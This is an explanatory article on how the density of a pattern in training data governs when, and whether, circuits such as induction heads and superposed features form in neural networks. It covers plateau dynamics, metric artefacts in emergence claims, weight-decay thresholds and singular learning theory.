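# Data density thresholds and self-reinforcing circuit formation in neural network training

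## What a circuit is and what data density measures

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets their values from data. When researchers analyze trained networks, they often find that one ability, such as adding two numbers or continuing a repeated phrase, depends on a small set of internal parts working together, called a circuit. Circuits tend to form abruptly. A network can train for a long time with no sign of an ability and then acquire it within a small fraction of the run. Data density is how common the relevant pattern is in the training data, and it affects when the circuit forms and sometimes whether it forms at all. Part of the reason is self-reinforcement, in which growth in one part of a circuit speeds up learning in another.

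### Training and the parts of a transformer

Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of a word), and its loss on one prediction is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps, each using a batch, which is a small sample of the data. The computer works out how the loss on the batch would change if each weight rose slightly, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. A pattern that is missing from the batch contributes nothing directly to that step. Many training set-ups also apply weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero, so a mechanism that helps only on rare data has to grow against that pull.

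Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position, and each layer adds its output to those vectors. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query vector at position t and a key vector at every position it can read from, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key vector. The softmax function turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds information from those positions to the vector at position t, in proportion to the weights. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer applies the same nonlinear transformation to each position separately.

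### Circuits and the induction head

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat a network's computation as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP layers, or internal representations of single concepts, and the edges are the flows of information between them. A circuit is a subgraph whose parts jointly contribute to one computation or behaviour. They also warn that a published circuit may capture only some of the computation involved, so "the circuit for addition" usually means the part found so far.

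The standard example of a circuit is the induction circuit, which consists of two attention heads in different layers. If a text begins "Ada Kovacs opened the letter" and later reaches "Ada" again, a reader expects "Kovacs" next. A transformer with two or more layers can make the same prediction in two steps (treating each name as one token). In an earlier layer, a previous-token head records at the position of "Kovacs" that the previous token was "Ada". In a later layer, the induction head at the new "Ada" attends to the position carrying that information and raises the probability of "Kovacs". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens: it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it makes that token more likely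 as output (copying). The test uses random tokens so that the model cannot rely on memorised phrases.

The search in the second step can't succeed until the first step works. Olsson and colleagues tested this dependence by changing the architecture so that each key included information from the previous token, which meant the model didn't have to learn the first step. One-layer models, which otherwise never develop in-context learning (solving a task from information in the input, without changing the model's weights), then developed it, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

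### Five measures of density

Studies of whether a pattern was common enough measure at least five different things. The first is the number of distinct examples in the training set. The second is the number of distinct tasks, or task diversity, which counts the rules or item-label pairs behind those examples. Frequency inside a text is how often the pattern recurs within one document or input sequence. The share of a mixture is the fraction of all training tokens that come from the relevant source. Absolute count is the number of times the pattern appears over the whole training run, including repeats.

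An invented corpus shows how much these can differ. It has one million documents of 1,000 tokens each. Nearly all are ordinary prose, but 2,000 are puzzle sheets with 100 lines of ten tokens each. In each line, a simple cipher turns one word into another. The sheets use four different ciphers. Only 20 of the sheets are distinct, with no lines in common, and each appears 100 times.

| Measure | Value in the corpus | A change that moves this measure alone |
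|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 2,000 distinct cipher lines | Replace the photocopies with new lines under the same four ciphers: 200,000 |
| Number of distinct tasks | 4 ciphers | Rewrite the same number of lines under 40 ciphers: 40 |
| Frequency inside a text | 100 lines per 1,000 tokens of a sheet | Scatter the lines through the prose, one per document: 1 per 1,000 |
| Share of the mixture | 0.2% of tokens | Add another billion tokens of prose: 0.1% |
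| Absolute count | 200,000 lines in one pass | Train for a second pass over everything: 400,000 |

The cipher pattern is very dense within each sheet, and the network encounters it 200,000 times, but it makes up only a tiny share of the corpus. There are also only four ciphers, so a network might do well by memorising each one and never learn to work out an unfamiliar cipher from the lines in front of it. Which of these measures matters depends on the circuit. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Chan and colleagues in which in-context learning emerged only when items came in bursts within a sequence and the data had a long tail of rare classes. When the same content was spread evenly, the networks stored the answers in their weights instead.

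Experiments also tend to change a source's share of the training data and its absolute count together. In a run of fixed length, raising the share raises the count by the same factor, so separating their effects requires a second run of a different length.

### Delays, thresholds and circuits that disappear

Suppose a circuit forms once the network has trained on two million tokens of its pattern, however thinly they are spread. If the pattern makes up a fraction ρ of the data, the circuit forms after 2,000,000/ρ tokens of training. Halving the density doubles the wait, so a low density above zero delays the circuit but doesn't prevent it. An experimenter who stops every run at two billion tokens will see no circuit below ρ = 0.1% and may well report a threshold there, but runs ten times as long would move that apparent threshold to 0.01%.

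A density threshold can persist under longer training only if something opposes the circuit's growth. Weight decay can do this. If the gradient from the data scales with density while the decay strength stays fixed, then below some density the decay outweighs the gradient at every step, and longer training doesn't help the circuit form. In practice, researchers observe a threshold density for a given run, below which the circuit either does not form before training ends or cannot persist. Runs of different lengths are needed to tell whether this reflects a strict threshold or a long delay.

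A single failed training run is weak evidence about whether the data were dense enough, because chance also affects whether and when a model learns a task. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the Pythia models, a public family of language models with saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds (random starting conditions) per size. The task was to continue a repeated string of numbers. Some of the smaller models learned it at widely scattered times, and others had not learned it when training stopped at step 143,000. All ten models with 160 million parameters learned it, as did all ten with 410 million.

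When training is repeated with many random seeds, a density threshold can look more like a change in the probability that a run succeeds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a trained model with 0.5 billion parameters, randomly reset its last attention layer and output layer, and continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most runs scored near zero because the model could not produce an answer in the right format. At 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs reached roughly the guessing level or better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters recovered similar abilities at much lower shares of exam questions. This difference can't be attributed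 to model size alone, because the larger model made five passes over its data and the smaller one made two, which also changed the number of exam questions each saw. Both models were also relearning a skill from their original training, which may be easier than learning it from scratch.

Forming a circuit and keeping it can require different data densities. Barez and colleagues describe synthetic experiments in which in-context learning arose and was then replaced by answers stored in the weights, while the training loss was still falling. In ungrokking, a network that has learned a general rule goes back to memorisation when training continues on too few examples. Researchers who measured only at the end of training would find no circuit in either case and miss that one had formed.

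### What "phase transition" means

Many papers call the abrupt appearance of a circuit a phase transition. In physics the term has a stricter meaning. An external condition such as temperature (the control parameter) varies, and a quantity describing the state of the whole system (the order parameter) changes in response. In a first-order transition the order parameter jumps, as the density of water does when it boils. In a second-order transition it moves away from zero continuously, starting at a definite critical point. Strictly speaking, neither can happen in a finite system. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) explains that the mathematical break appears only in the limit of infinitely many components.

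A sharp bend in a training curve meets few of these conditions. Its horizontal axis is usually training time, which is not a control parameter. A kettle boils at a particular minute, but the time does not determine whether water is liquid or steam. Barez and colleagues use the term broadly for any qualitative shift, without assuming that behaviour and internals change together or discontinuously, and Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, call the usage colloquial. Two plainer terms are enough for most cases. A plateau is a stretch of training when performance on a task hardly changes before it improves sharply, and the emergence point is the step or token count at which a circuit's score begins to rise sharply.

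The physicist's sense of "phase transition" applies in at least one case where the control parameter is a data density. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single attention layer that has to copy the previous token, which is the first half of an induction circuit. The control parameter is the number of training examples, P, and the order parameters are the strengths of two competing attention patterns, one spread evenly over all positions and one fixed on the previous token. In a large-system limit, the copying pattern overtakes the even one at a definite P, and in the experiments the loss drops sharply near P = 300. With a linear function in place of the softmax, the network first went through a second-order transition to even attention and then shifted gradually towards copying, which physicists call a crossover. The same task and data can therefore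 lead to copying abruptly or gradually, depending on one function in the architecture. The theory identifies which pattern the data favour at each P, but does not predict how long training takes to reach it.

### Whether the jumps are real

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) raised the main objection to claims that abilities appear suddenly, which is that the scoring rule can create the jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. Exact match gives credit only when all ten are right, which happens with probability p¹⁰.

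| Per-token accuracy p | Chance of an exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4.0 |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 3.0 |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 34.9% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 0.1 |

Per-token accuracy can rise steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 while exact match stays near zero. Most of the improvement in exact match appears only after per-token accuracy passes 0.8. Small test sets make the early progress even harder to detect. At a per-token accuracy of 0.6, a model will more often than not get every question wrong on a 100-question test.

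Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic tasks with the GPT-3 family of models. The jump with model size disappeared when they counted wrong tokens, and with larger test sets, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for over 92% of the claimed sudden abilities. They compared finished models of different sizes, whereas most claims about circuits concern one network over time, but the arithmetic in the table applies to both.

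The replies use continuous scores. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that MMLU accuracy stayed at chance until a model's general training loss fell to about 2.2, and that the probability of the correct choice also began to rise only there. A second continuous measure, the Brier score (the squared gap between predicted probabilities and the truth), was already improving before that point. Du and colleagues correctly argue that a better Brier score need not mean better answers, but only one of the two continuous measures supports their case. Zhao and colleagues have stronger evidence. Their runs still split into two groups when they measured loss instead of accuracy, and a statistical test on the 10% mixture rejected the hypothesis that the runs formed a single group (p < 0.001).

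Studies of single training runs support the same conclusion. Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability of one correct token, which avoids the distortion caused by multiplying probabilities across ten tokens. That probability stayed very low, then rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints. Probability can still make steady progress look abrupt, because it is the exponential of minus the loss. A steady fall in loss from 8 to 4 raises it only from 0.03% to 1.8%. Their synthetic experiments avoid this problem because the loss itself stayed flat for long stretches and dropped in steps, each matching one newly learned piece of the rule. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports a milder version for grammar, where the log-likelihood margin between correct and incorrect sentences generally grew over the same interval as accuracy.

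The sceptical position still has support. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) predicts that sudden abilities will turn gradual under continuous scores, but accepts that a jump in a continuous score would be evidence of a real discontinuity. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Sun and Wang's re-analysis of two public leaderboard snapshots, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, in which none of twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. However, such benchmarks average over many questions, which can hide jumps. Kangaslahti and colleagues split a smooth training loss by individual example and then by direction of movement in the weights, and found abrupt improvements at different times, including one for carrying a digit in addition.

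Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, and that nobody yet has a general way to tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism. A network can also change internally while its loss is flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that small transformers often hold a partial solution during the plateau while their attention patterns slowly move towards the right ones. When they intervened directly on the attention, the length of the plateau changed significantly, which suggests that the slow learning of attention patterns is a main cause of the delay.

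## Why attention circuits start slowly and then form quickly

An attention head helps a network only if later weights use the information it moves, and those weights can learn only from information that reaches them. Early in training neither part works, so the gradient on each is tiny. As one part improves, the gradient on the other grows, and both learn faster. This self-reinforcement accounts for both the long plateau and the fast rise that follows. By itself, it means that low data density only delays the circuit. For there to be a threshold density below which the circuit doesn't form, there must be another factor, such as weight decay or a competing solution that needs less data.

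### A model with two weights

An invented model with only two weights, a and b, shows the difference. Its output is the product ab, the correct output is 1, and c is the density, here the share of training examples that contain the pattern. Weight decay has strength L:

loss = c(1 − ab)²/2 + L(a² + b²)/2

The gradient that the data exert on a is proportional to b, and the gradient on b is proportional to a. If both weights start at the same small value u, they stay equal, and training in very small steps follows

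du/dt = u[c(1 − u²) − L]

The product u² measures the circuit's strength. Without decay, it takes about 4.6/c to rise from 0.0001 to 0.5. Half of that time passes before u² reaches 0.01, when the loss has fallen by only 2%. The rise from 0.1 to 0.5 takes less than a quarter of the total time. A low density slows this growth but doesn't prevent it.

With decay, however, the bracket is close to c − L while u is small. If L = 0.05 and c is below 0.05, the circuit therefore shrinks from the start and keeps shrinking however long training lasts. Above that density, it grows to a final strength of 1 − L/c. Each wait in the table is the time the circuit takes to grow from u² = 0.0001 to half of its final strength.

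| Density c | Wait without decay | Final strength with L = 0.05 | Wait with L = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4.6 | 0.95 | 4.8 |
| 0.20 | 23 | 0.75 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 46 | 0.50 | 85 |
| 0.06 | 77 | 0.17 | 371 |
| 0.04 | 115 | 0 | never |

Growth becomes very slow just above the threshold, so runs that stopped at time 200 would put it too high.

The threshold exists because the output is a product of weights. A model with a single weight and the same decay L settles at c/(c + L), which is above zero at every density c (0.44 at c = 0.04). It also learns fastest at the start, so it has no plateau.

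*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) derived the same long plateaus and rapid transitions exactly for deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) proved that simple linear regression has no phase transition, but a network with one hidden layer has one where the decay strength equals the signal, meaning the size of the average product of input and output. A pattern that occurs in fewer examples contributes less to that average, so the signal depends on the pattern's density in the data.

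Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, extended the result to networks with many inputs and outputs, which have to learn several independent relations between them. The two-weight model is the case with a single relation. A network with one hidden layer learns a relation only if the relation's strength in the data exceeds the decay. In their example the strengths are 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3, so with a decay of 0.4 the network learns the first two relations but not the third. Their exact formulas require the correlations among the inputs to line up with the relations to be learned. With more hidden layers the onset becomes a jump, and zero remains a local minimum even when a better solution exists, so a network that starts with very small weights can stay there.

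### Learning to attend to one token

In attention, the two factors are the weight placed on the right token and the weights that turn that token into an answer. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that isolates them. (Attention is sparse when it concentrates on a few positions.) Each input is a sequence of T tokens, and each token is a vector of d random numbers. The correct output is a fixed linear transformation W* of the last token, so the network must learn to attend to that token and to apply W* to it.

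Their simplified layer has one trainable score per position, with no queries or keys. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and a matrix W multiplies the weighted average of the tokens. If attention starts uniform, W starts at zero and the steps are very small, then two numbers describe the whole of training. One is w, the extent to which W has moved towards W*, which ends near √d. The other is Δa, the gap between the last token's score and the scores of the rest. The attention on the last token is α = 1/(1 + (T − 1)e^(−Δa)), which starts at 1/T. The two numbers change according to

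dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w/(d(T − 1))

dΔa/dt = α(1 − α) × [w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w²/(d(T − 1))]

In the first equation, the first term is the signal from the relevant token, and the second term comes from the irrelevant tokens. The bracket in the second equation contains the same two contributions.

Every term in the second equation contains w, so the attention score cannot change while w is zero. If W maps every token to zero, attending to a different token doesn't change the output. The output weight can grow from the start, because uniform attention already includes a fraction 1/T of the right token, though its initial speed is only 1/(T√d). Early on, w grows in proportion to time and Δa in proportion to time squared. After that, more attention to the right token strengthens the training signal for w, and a larger w strengthens the training signal for attention.

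If this account is right, giving the network the correct attention pattern should remove the plateau. Baherwani and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, in which a fixed local rule turns one row of coloured cells into the next. A small transformer had to infer the rule and predict the following rows. Longer rows produced longer plateaus, and at 512 cells no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. When they biased attention towards the correct cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every row length. Varying the number of possible rules or colours did not change the plateau's length.

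They found similar evidence in the Pythia language models. They took the checkpoint just before a capability appeared and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the next checkpoint. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the weights that use those patterns must have been largely ready. That fits the order in the equations, although the test covers only the last interval before the jump.

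The plateau can occur without softmax. Gopalani and Hu used linear attention to rule out vanishing softmax gradients as the cause, and their networks still learned abruptly.

### How long the plateau lasts

Close to the starting point the two equations are nearly linear, and Zucchet and colleagues solved that version for the time the loss takes to fall by a fraction ε:

escape time = (T√d/2) × ln(2εT√d)

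The square root applies only to d. The formula in the body of the paper omits the 2 inside the logarithm, but the appendix derivation includes it. For d = 64 and T = 512, T√d is 4,096. With ε = 0.8, the escape time is 2,048 × ln(6,554), or about 18,000 units of training time (16,600 without the 2). If the relevant token appears B times in the sequence, T/B replaces T. If it appears four times, the escape time is 512 × ln(1,638), or about 3,800 units, which is four to five times shorter.

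These figures overstate the wait, because the linear version leaves out the exponential growth of α as the score rises. Simulations of the full equations gave a fitted law of

plateau length = 1.51 × T^0.99 × B^(−0.99) × d^0.49

which comes to about 5,600 without repetition and 1,400 with it. A rough calculation that keeps the exponential and ignores the irrelevant tokens gives 1.25 × T√d, or 5,100, so the missing exponential explains most of the gap. The linear formula does get the main dependence right, since the wait is close to proportional to T√d/B.

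The density here is B/T, the frequency of the relevant token in a sequence. Halving it roughly doubles the wait before the circuit forms, as in the two-weight model without decay. Because the equations contain no decay term, a low frequency delays the circuit but doesn't prevent it from forming.

### Transformers obey similar laws with different exponents

Zucchet and colleagues then trained standard transformers with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight according to its recent gradients. This time they put the relevant token at a random position and marked it with an extra input feature. Power laws still fitted the plateau lengths, but the exponents changed substantially.

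| Set-up | Exponent for sequence length | Exponent for dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified layer, very small steps | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Two layers, four heads, Adam | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| One layer, one head, Adam | 0.57 | 1.31 |
| One layer, one head, plain stochastic gradient descent | 1.07 | 1.44 |

Fourfold repetition within a sequence shortens the plateau by a factor of three in the two-layer transformer and by a factor of four in the simplified layer. Doubling the dimension makes the plateau 2.4 times as long in the transformer and 1.4 times as long in the simplified layer. Keeping the relevant token at one position throughout training roughly halved the length exponent of the one-layer Adam model, to about 0.3. On the hardest versions, Adam was nearly a hundred times faster than plain gradient descent. The theory therefore predicts which properties of the data cause delay, but predicting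 the length of the delay in a new network requires measuring the exponents there.

The effect of model size is less settled. In these experiments, adding heads lengthened the plateau slightly (an exponent of 0.16) and adding layers barely changed it, though the researchers did not retune the learning rate for each size. Baherwani and colleagues found that extra heads consistently lowered the final loss on both their synthetic tasks. They suggest that each head can learn the pattern separately, so adding heads raises the chance that at least one does.

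A harder test is associative recall, in which the network reads a list of key-value pairs, then sees one of the keys again and must produce its value. An induction head, which needs sparse attention in two layers, solves this task. For a four-layer transformer, the time to reach 5% accuracy grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25 and with the vocabulary size to the power 0.79, so doubling the number of pairs made it almost five times longer. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the exponent for the number of pairs is so high because two attention patterns have to develop together, each adding its own dependence on length, but they did not test this.

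The two patterns appeared together in a single jump. Tasks whose attention patterns are useful separately behave differently. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) found that a transformer learned such patterns one at a time, in order of statistical importance. All its heads first focused on the most important pattern and specialised later. In the stepwise task from Baherwani and colleagues, each output bit depended on the same number of input bits, and the order of the steps varied with the random seed.

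### Why repetition across examples helps early and costs later

Repeating one item across many training examples also shortens the plateau, by a different route. Zucchet and colleagues replaced the relevant token, with probability p, by one fixed vector that was the same every time. W quickly learns the right output for that vector because so many examples contain it. This partial success is enough to draw attention to the correct position, and the improved attention then speeds up learning for all other vectors. The predicted plateau length is proportional to

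T√d/√(p²d + (1 − p)²)

At d = 64, setting p to 0.1 shortens the plateau by 17%, and setting it to 0.5 cuts the plateau to a quarter of its length. At p = 1, the plateau's length no longer depends on the dimension, because there is only one direction left to learn.

The advantage of repetition is temporary. Once attention has formed, most of the remaining error lies in directions that the repeated vector does not cover. Only a fraction 1 − p of the examples carry information about those directions, so a run on more varied data eventually overtakes the run with more repetition.

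Repeating the queried key within the context made associative recall emerge up to four times sooner in full transformers, and favouring two particular tokens as queries made it emerge up to twice as soon, even on unrepeated test sequences. With too much repetition, these networks also overfit, learning strategies that failed on sequences without repetition. For example, choosing the most frequent value works when the queried key appears several times in the context, but not when each key appears once. In some runs with heavy repetition, test accuracy began to recover late in training, which Zucchet and colleagues attribute to the few unrepeated sequences in the training data. The results suggest starting with repetitive data and making it more varied over time, but the researchers did not train on such a schedule.

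### A threshold in the number of examples

The simplified layer's equations follow the average loss over all possible sequences, so training time is limited but data is not. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) analysed the opposite situation. They fixed a set of n training examples and asked which solution has the lowest loss on it, regardless of how long training takes to reach it.

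Their attention layer uses the same weights for queries and keys. Each input has two tokens, again vectors of d random numbers, and the layer adds a known position vector to each. The correct outputs come from a target attention pattern with a fixed part that depends only on position and a content part that depends on how strongly each token aligns with a hidden direction. A parameter ω sets the share of the fixed part.

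The loss has two relevant minima. At the positional minimum, the trained weights align with the position vectors and have no overlap with the hidden direction. At the semantic minimum, they align with the hidden direction and are insensitive to position. Cui and colleagues found similar alternatives in a more ordinary network, a small transformer trained to count how often each token occurs in a sequence. In one solution, attention hardly depended on the tokens. In the other, the model attended to matching tokens. Both were close to 100% accurate.

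In the limit where n and d grow together, the positional minimum has the lower loss when the ratio n/d is below a critical value, and the semantic minimum does when it is above. At the critical value, the lowest-loss solution's overlap with the hidden direction jumps from zero to a nonzero value, and its error on new inputs drops. The critical value generally rises with ω, because a fainter content signal takes more examples to identify.

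This threshold arises from competition between two solutions that need different amounts of data. A positional rule for two tokens consists of four numbers regardless of d, so very few examples determine it. The hidden direction consists of d numbers, so the number of examples needed to identify it grows in proportion to d. The loss at each minimum changes smoothly as examples accumulate, but the best solution changes abruptly when the two losses cross. The copying threshold that Lavie and colleagues derived also comes from two competing minima. With softmax attention, the number of examples needed to reach it grows roughly as T(ln T)² for sequences of length T, so going from 100 to 200 tokens multiplies that number by about 2.6.

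The jump requires separate minima. *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (2025) describes a variant in which the target's position information is inside the softmax. In that variant, the best solution moves smoothly from content to position as ω rises.

More passes over the same examples would eventually end a delay like the one in the simplified layer, but they would not change which of the other model's two minima is lower, because n is the number of distinct examples.

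The critical ratio also does not determine whether training finds the better solution. Gradient descent reached each minimum when Cui and colleagues started it nearby, but starting near the semantic minimum required using the hidden direction that the network was supposed to learn. From random starts, some runs reached one of the two minima and others reached neither. In larger dimensions, runs reached the semantic minimum less often than the positional one, even at a ratio of 2, and a considerable number reached neither. *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* reports that in some settings training converges more slowly because it first moves at right angles to the direction of the best solutions.

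## Feature density in the toy model of superposition

The attention models above have only one pattern to learn, but a language model has to learn a huge number in limited space. Whether a pattern is common enough to be learned therefore depends partly on the others competing for that space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this competition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using a network small enough to solve partly by hand.

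Each input is a list of numbers called features. A feature stands for some property of the input, such as whether a word belongs to a clause about music. In most inputs it is zero, and otherwise it takes a random value between 0 and 1. Data density here means p, the probability that a feature is active (not zero). The network squeezes the list x through a hidden layer with fewer dimensions than there are features, then tries to rebuild it:

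output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets called biases. Column i of the matrix W is the direction in the hidden layer that holds feature i, and the network uses the same column to read the feature back. That direction and its bias make up the feature's circuit. The loss weights the squared error on each feature by that feature's importance.

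Without the ReLU, the best network stores only as many features as it has hidden dimensions. Adding the ReLU often lets a network do better by storing more features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and did not store the other three. At a density of 0.2, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At a density of 0.1, it stored all five features, arranged as a pentagon.

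### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension. The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I. There are three natural solutions.

With W = [1, 0], the network stores only the first feature. It stores nothing about the second, so the best output for that feature is always its average, p/2, which leaves an error equal to the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4. With W = [0, 1], the roles are reversed. With W = [1, −1], the network stores both features in opposite directions, so the hidden value is x₁ − x₂. If only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the output with the wrong sign and the reconstruction is perfect. If both are active, they partly cancel, and each output falls short by the smaller of the two values. Both are active with probability p², and the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 has an average square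 of 1/6.

| Solution | Loss |
|---|---|
| Extra feature left out | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| First feature left out, extra feature has the dimension | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Both in superposition | (1 + I)p²/6 |

At low density, leaving a feature out adds loss proportional to p, while collisions add loss proportional to p². Superposition therefore gives a lower loss once the features are rare enough. The boundary, where the losses are equal, is p = 4I/(2 + 5I) when I is at most 1, and p = 4/(5 + 2I) when it is larger.

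| Importance of the extra feature | Density below which both are stored | Feature left out above that density |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | Extra |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | Extra |
| 1 | 0.57 | Either |
| 2 | 0.44 | First |
| 10 | 0.16 | First |

These values are for stored weights fixed at 1 or −1 with biases fixed at zero, and tuning the weights and biases would move the boundaries a little. Elhage and colleagues compared a similar calculated map with trained networks, ten for each combination of density and importance, and found the same three regions with sharp borders. They call the change a first-order phase change because two loss curves cross, which puts a kink in the lowest achievable loss. The kink is exact even with two features because it comes from taking the lower of two curves, not from averaging over many components.

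The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns against treating low density as a criterion for superposition in every model. In a quadratic version of the toy model, superposition depends on the fourth moment, the average fourth power of a feature's value. Rare features often have a large fourth moment relative to their variance, but the threshold depends on the exact loss and on how the features are centred.

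### When a rare feature loses its place

In the table, the density of both features falls together. Lowering only the extra feature's density doesn't make the model stop storing it, because the benefit of storing it and the error from collisions shrink in the same proportion. Whether the model stores it depends on how often the other feature in that dimension is active.

In a more crowded network, a feature can be too rare to be worth storing. Elhage and colleagues took five equally important features in two dimensions, each with density 0.05, and made one of them rarer. The pentagon deformed, giving the rare feature less space. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched to storing the four common features as two opposite pairs and leaving the rare one out. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are only 72° apart, so an active feature leaks into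 its neighbours' outputs, and the negative biases that suppress the leak distort the outputs slightly. This distortion affects the four common features whenever they are active, whether or not the fifth is active too. As the fifth feature gets rarer, the benefit of storing it shrinks, but most of the distortion remains.

This threshold density depends on the network's width. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same model with 10,000 equally important features and hidden layers of many widths. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one stored and one almost absent, even when all of them had the same density. The stored fraction rose continuously with width and reached 100% at a critical width proportional to

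E × ln(N/E)

where N is the number of features and E is the average number active in one input. With N = 10,000, the formula gives 265 for E = 50 and 461 for E = 100, up to a constant factor. Doubling every feature's density therefore raises the required width by about 70%. When Guo and colleagues gave the features unequal densities, the network stored the common ones first and the rarest last. A wider network can thus hold rarer features, which means that the threshold density falls as the model grows. Guo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sarkar and Deka on narrow networks trained to imitate a language model, whose loss stuck at a floor below a critical width of the same form.

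Longer training can't remove a threshold of this kind, because the solution that leaves the feature out has the lower loss. Low density also delays learning in the same model. For a single feature with a direction of length u and no bias, the growth rate of u is proportional to pu(1 − u²). This is the two-weight model without decay, so the delay grows as 1/p.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a replication in which this delay was misleading. After 1,500 steps, rare features seemed to share dimensions even though the network had a dimension for each, because they had appeared in too few batches. Extending the runs to 8,000 steps gave every feature its own dimension, with a loss near zero.

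Even with long training, gradient descent may miss the best solution. Elhage and colleagues found that training had trouble moving between geometries and often stopped at a worse one, so they trained each network several times and kept the best result. In larger toy models, features jumped between arrangements during training, and the loss dropped with each jump.

### The free energy formula

The calculations so far use the average loss over all possible inputs. With a finite number of examples, a solution's complexity also matters. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes how the balance between accuracy and complexity changes with the number of examples.

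The theory concerns Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of following one path through them. After n examples, the probability of a setting is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL), where L is its average loss on the examples. The free energy F of a region of settings is minus the logarithm of this product summed over the region, so the region with the lowest free energy has the most probability.

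A region's total depends on how low its loss gets and on how many settings come close to that minimum. Let the volume of settings within ε of the minimum shrink like ε^λ as ε goes to zero. The settings that count after n examples are those within about 1/n of the minimum, which occupy a volume of roughly n^(−λ). The region's total is then about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), and taking minus the logarithm gives

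F(n) = nL + λ log n

with smaller terms left out. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. In a statistical model where every one of d parameters matters separately, λ is d/2. Neural networks are singular, meaning that some changes to the weights leave the output the same, and these lower λ. In the two-weight model without decay, every pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly. Only one of the two directions changes the loss, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

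Suppose a second solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a coefficient higher by 2. It takes over when 0.01n exceeds 2 log n, which happens near n = 1,460.

| Examples n | Gain from lower loss, 0.01n | Cost of complexity, 2 log n | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.0 | 12.4 | 1,700 to 1 for the simpler solution |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 45 to 1 for the simpler solution |
| 1,460 | 14.6 | 14.6 | Even |
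| 2,000 | 20.0 | 15.2 | 120 to 1 for the more accurate solution |

Neither solution changes as n grows, yet doubling the data from 1,000 to 2,000 examples reverses the outcome almost completely.

The formula also relates this switch to data density. Suppose the more accurate solution has an extra circuit that lowers the loss by 0.1 on examples containing its pattern and has no effect on the rest. If 10% of examples contain the pattern, the circuit lowers the average loss by 0.01, and the switch comes at 1,460 examples, 146 of which contain the pattern. At 5% it comes at about 3,230 examples (162 with the pattern), and at 1% at about 19,800 (198 with the pattern). The pattern's share of the data can therefore be arbitrarily small if the dataset is large enough, while the required number of distinct examples containing it changes little. As with the threshold that Cui and colleagues found,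 further passes over the same data don't help.
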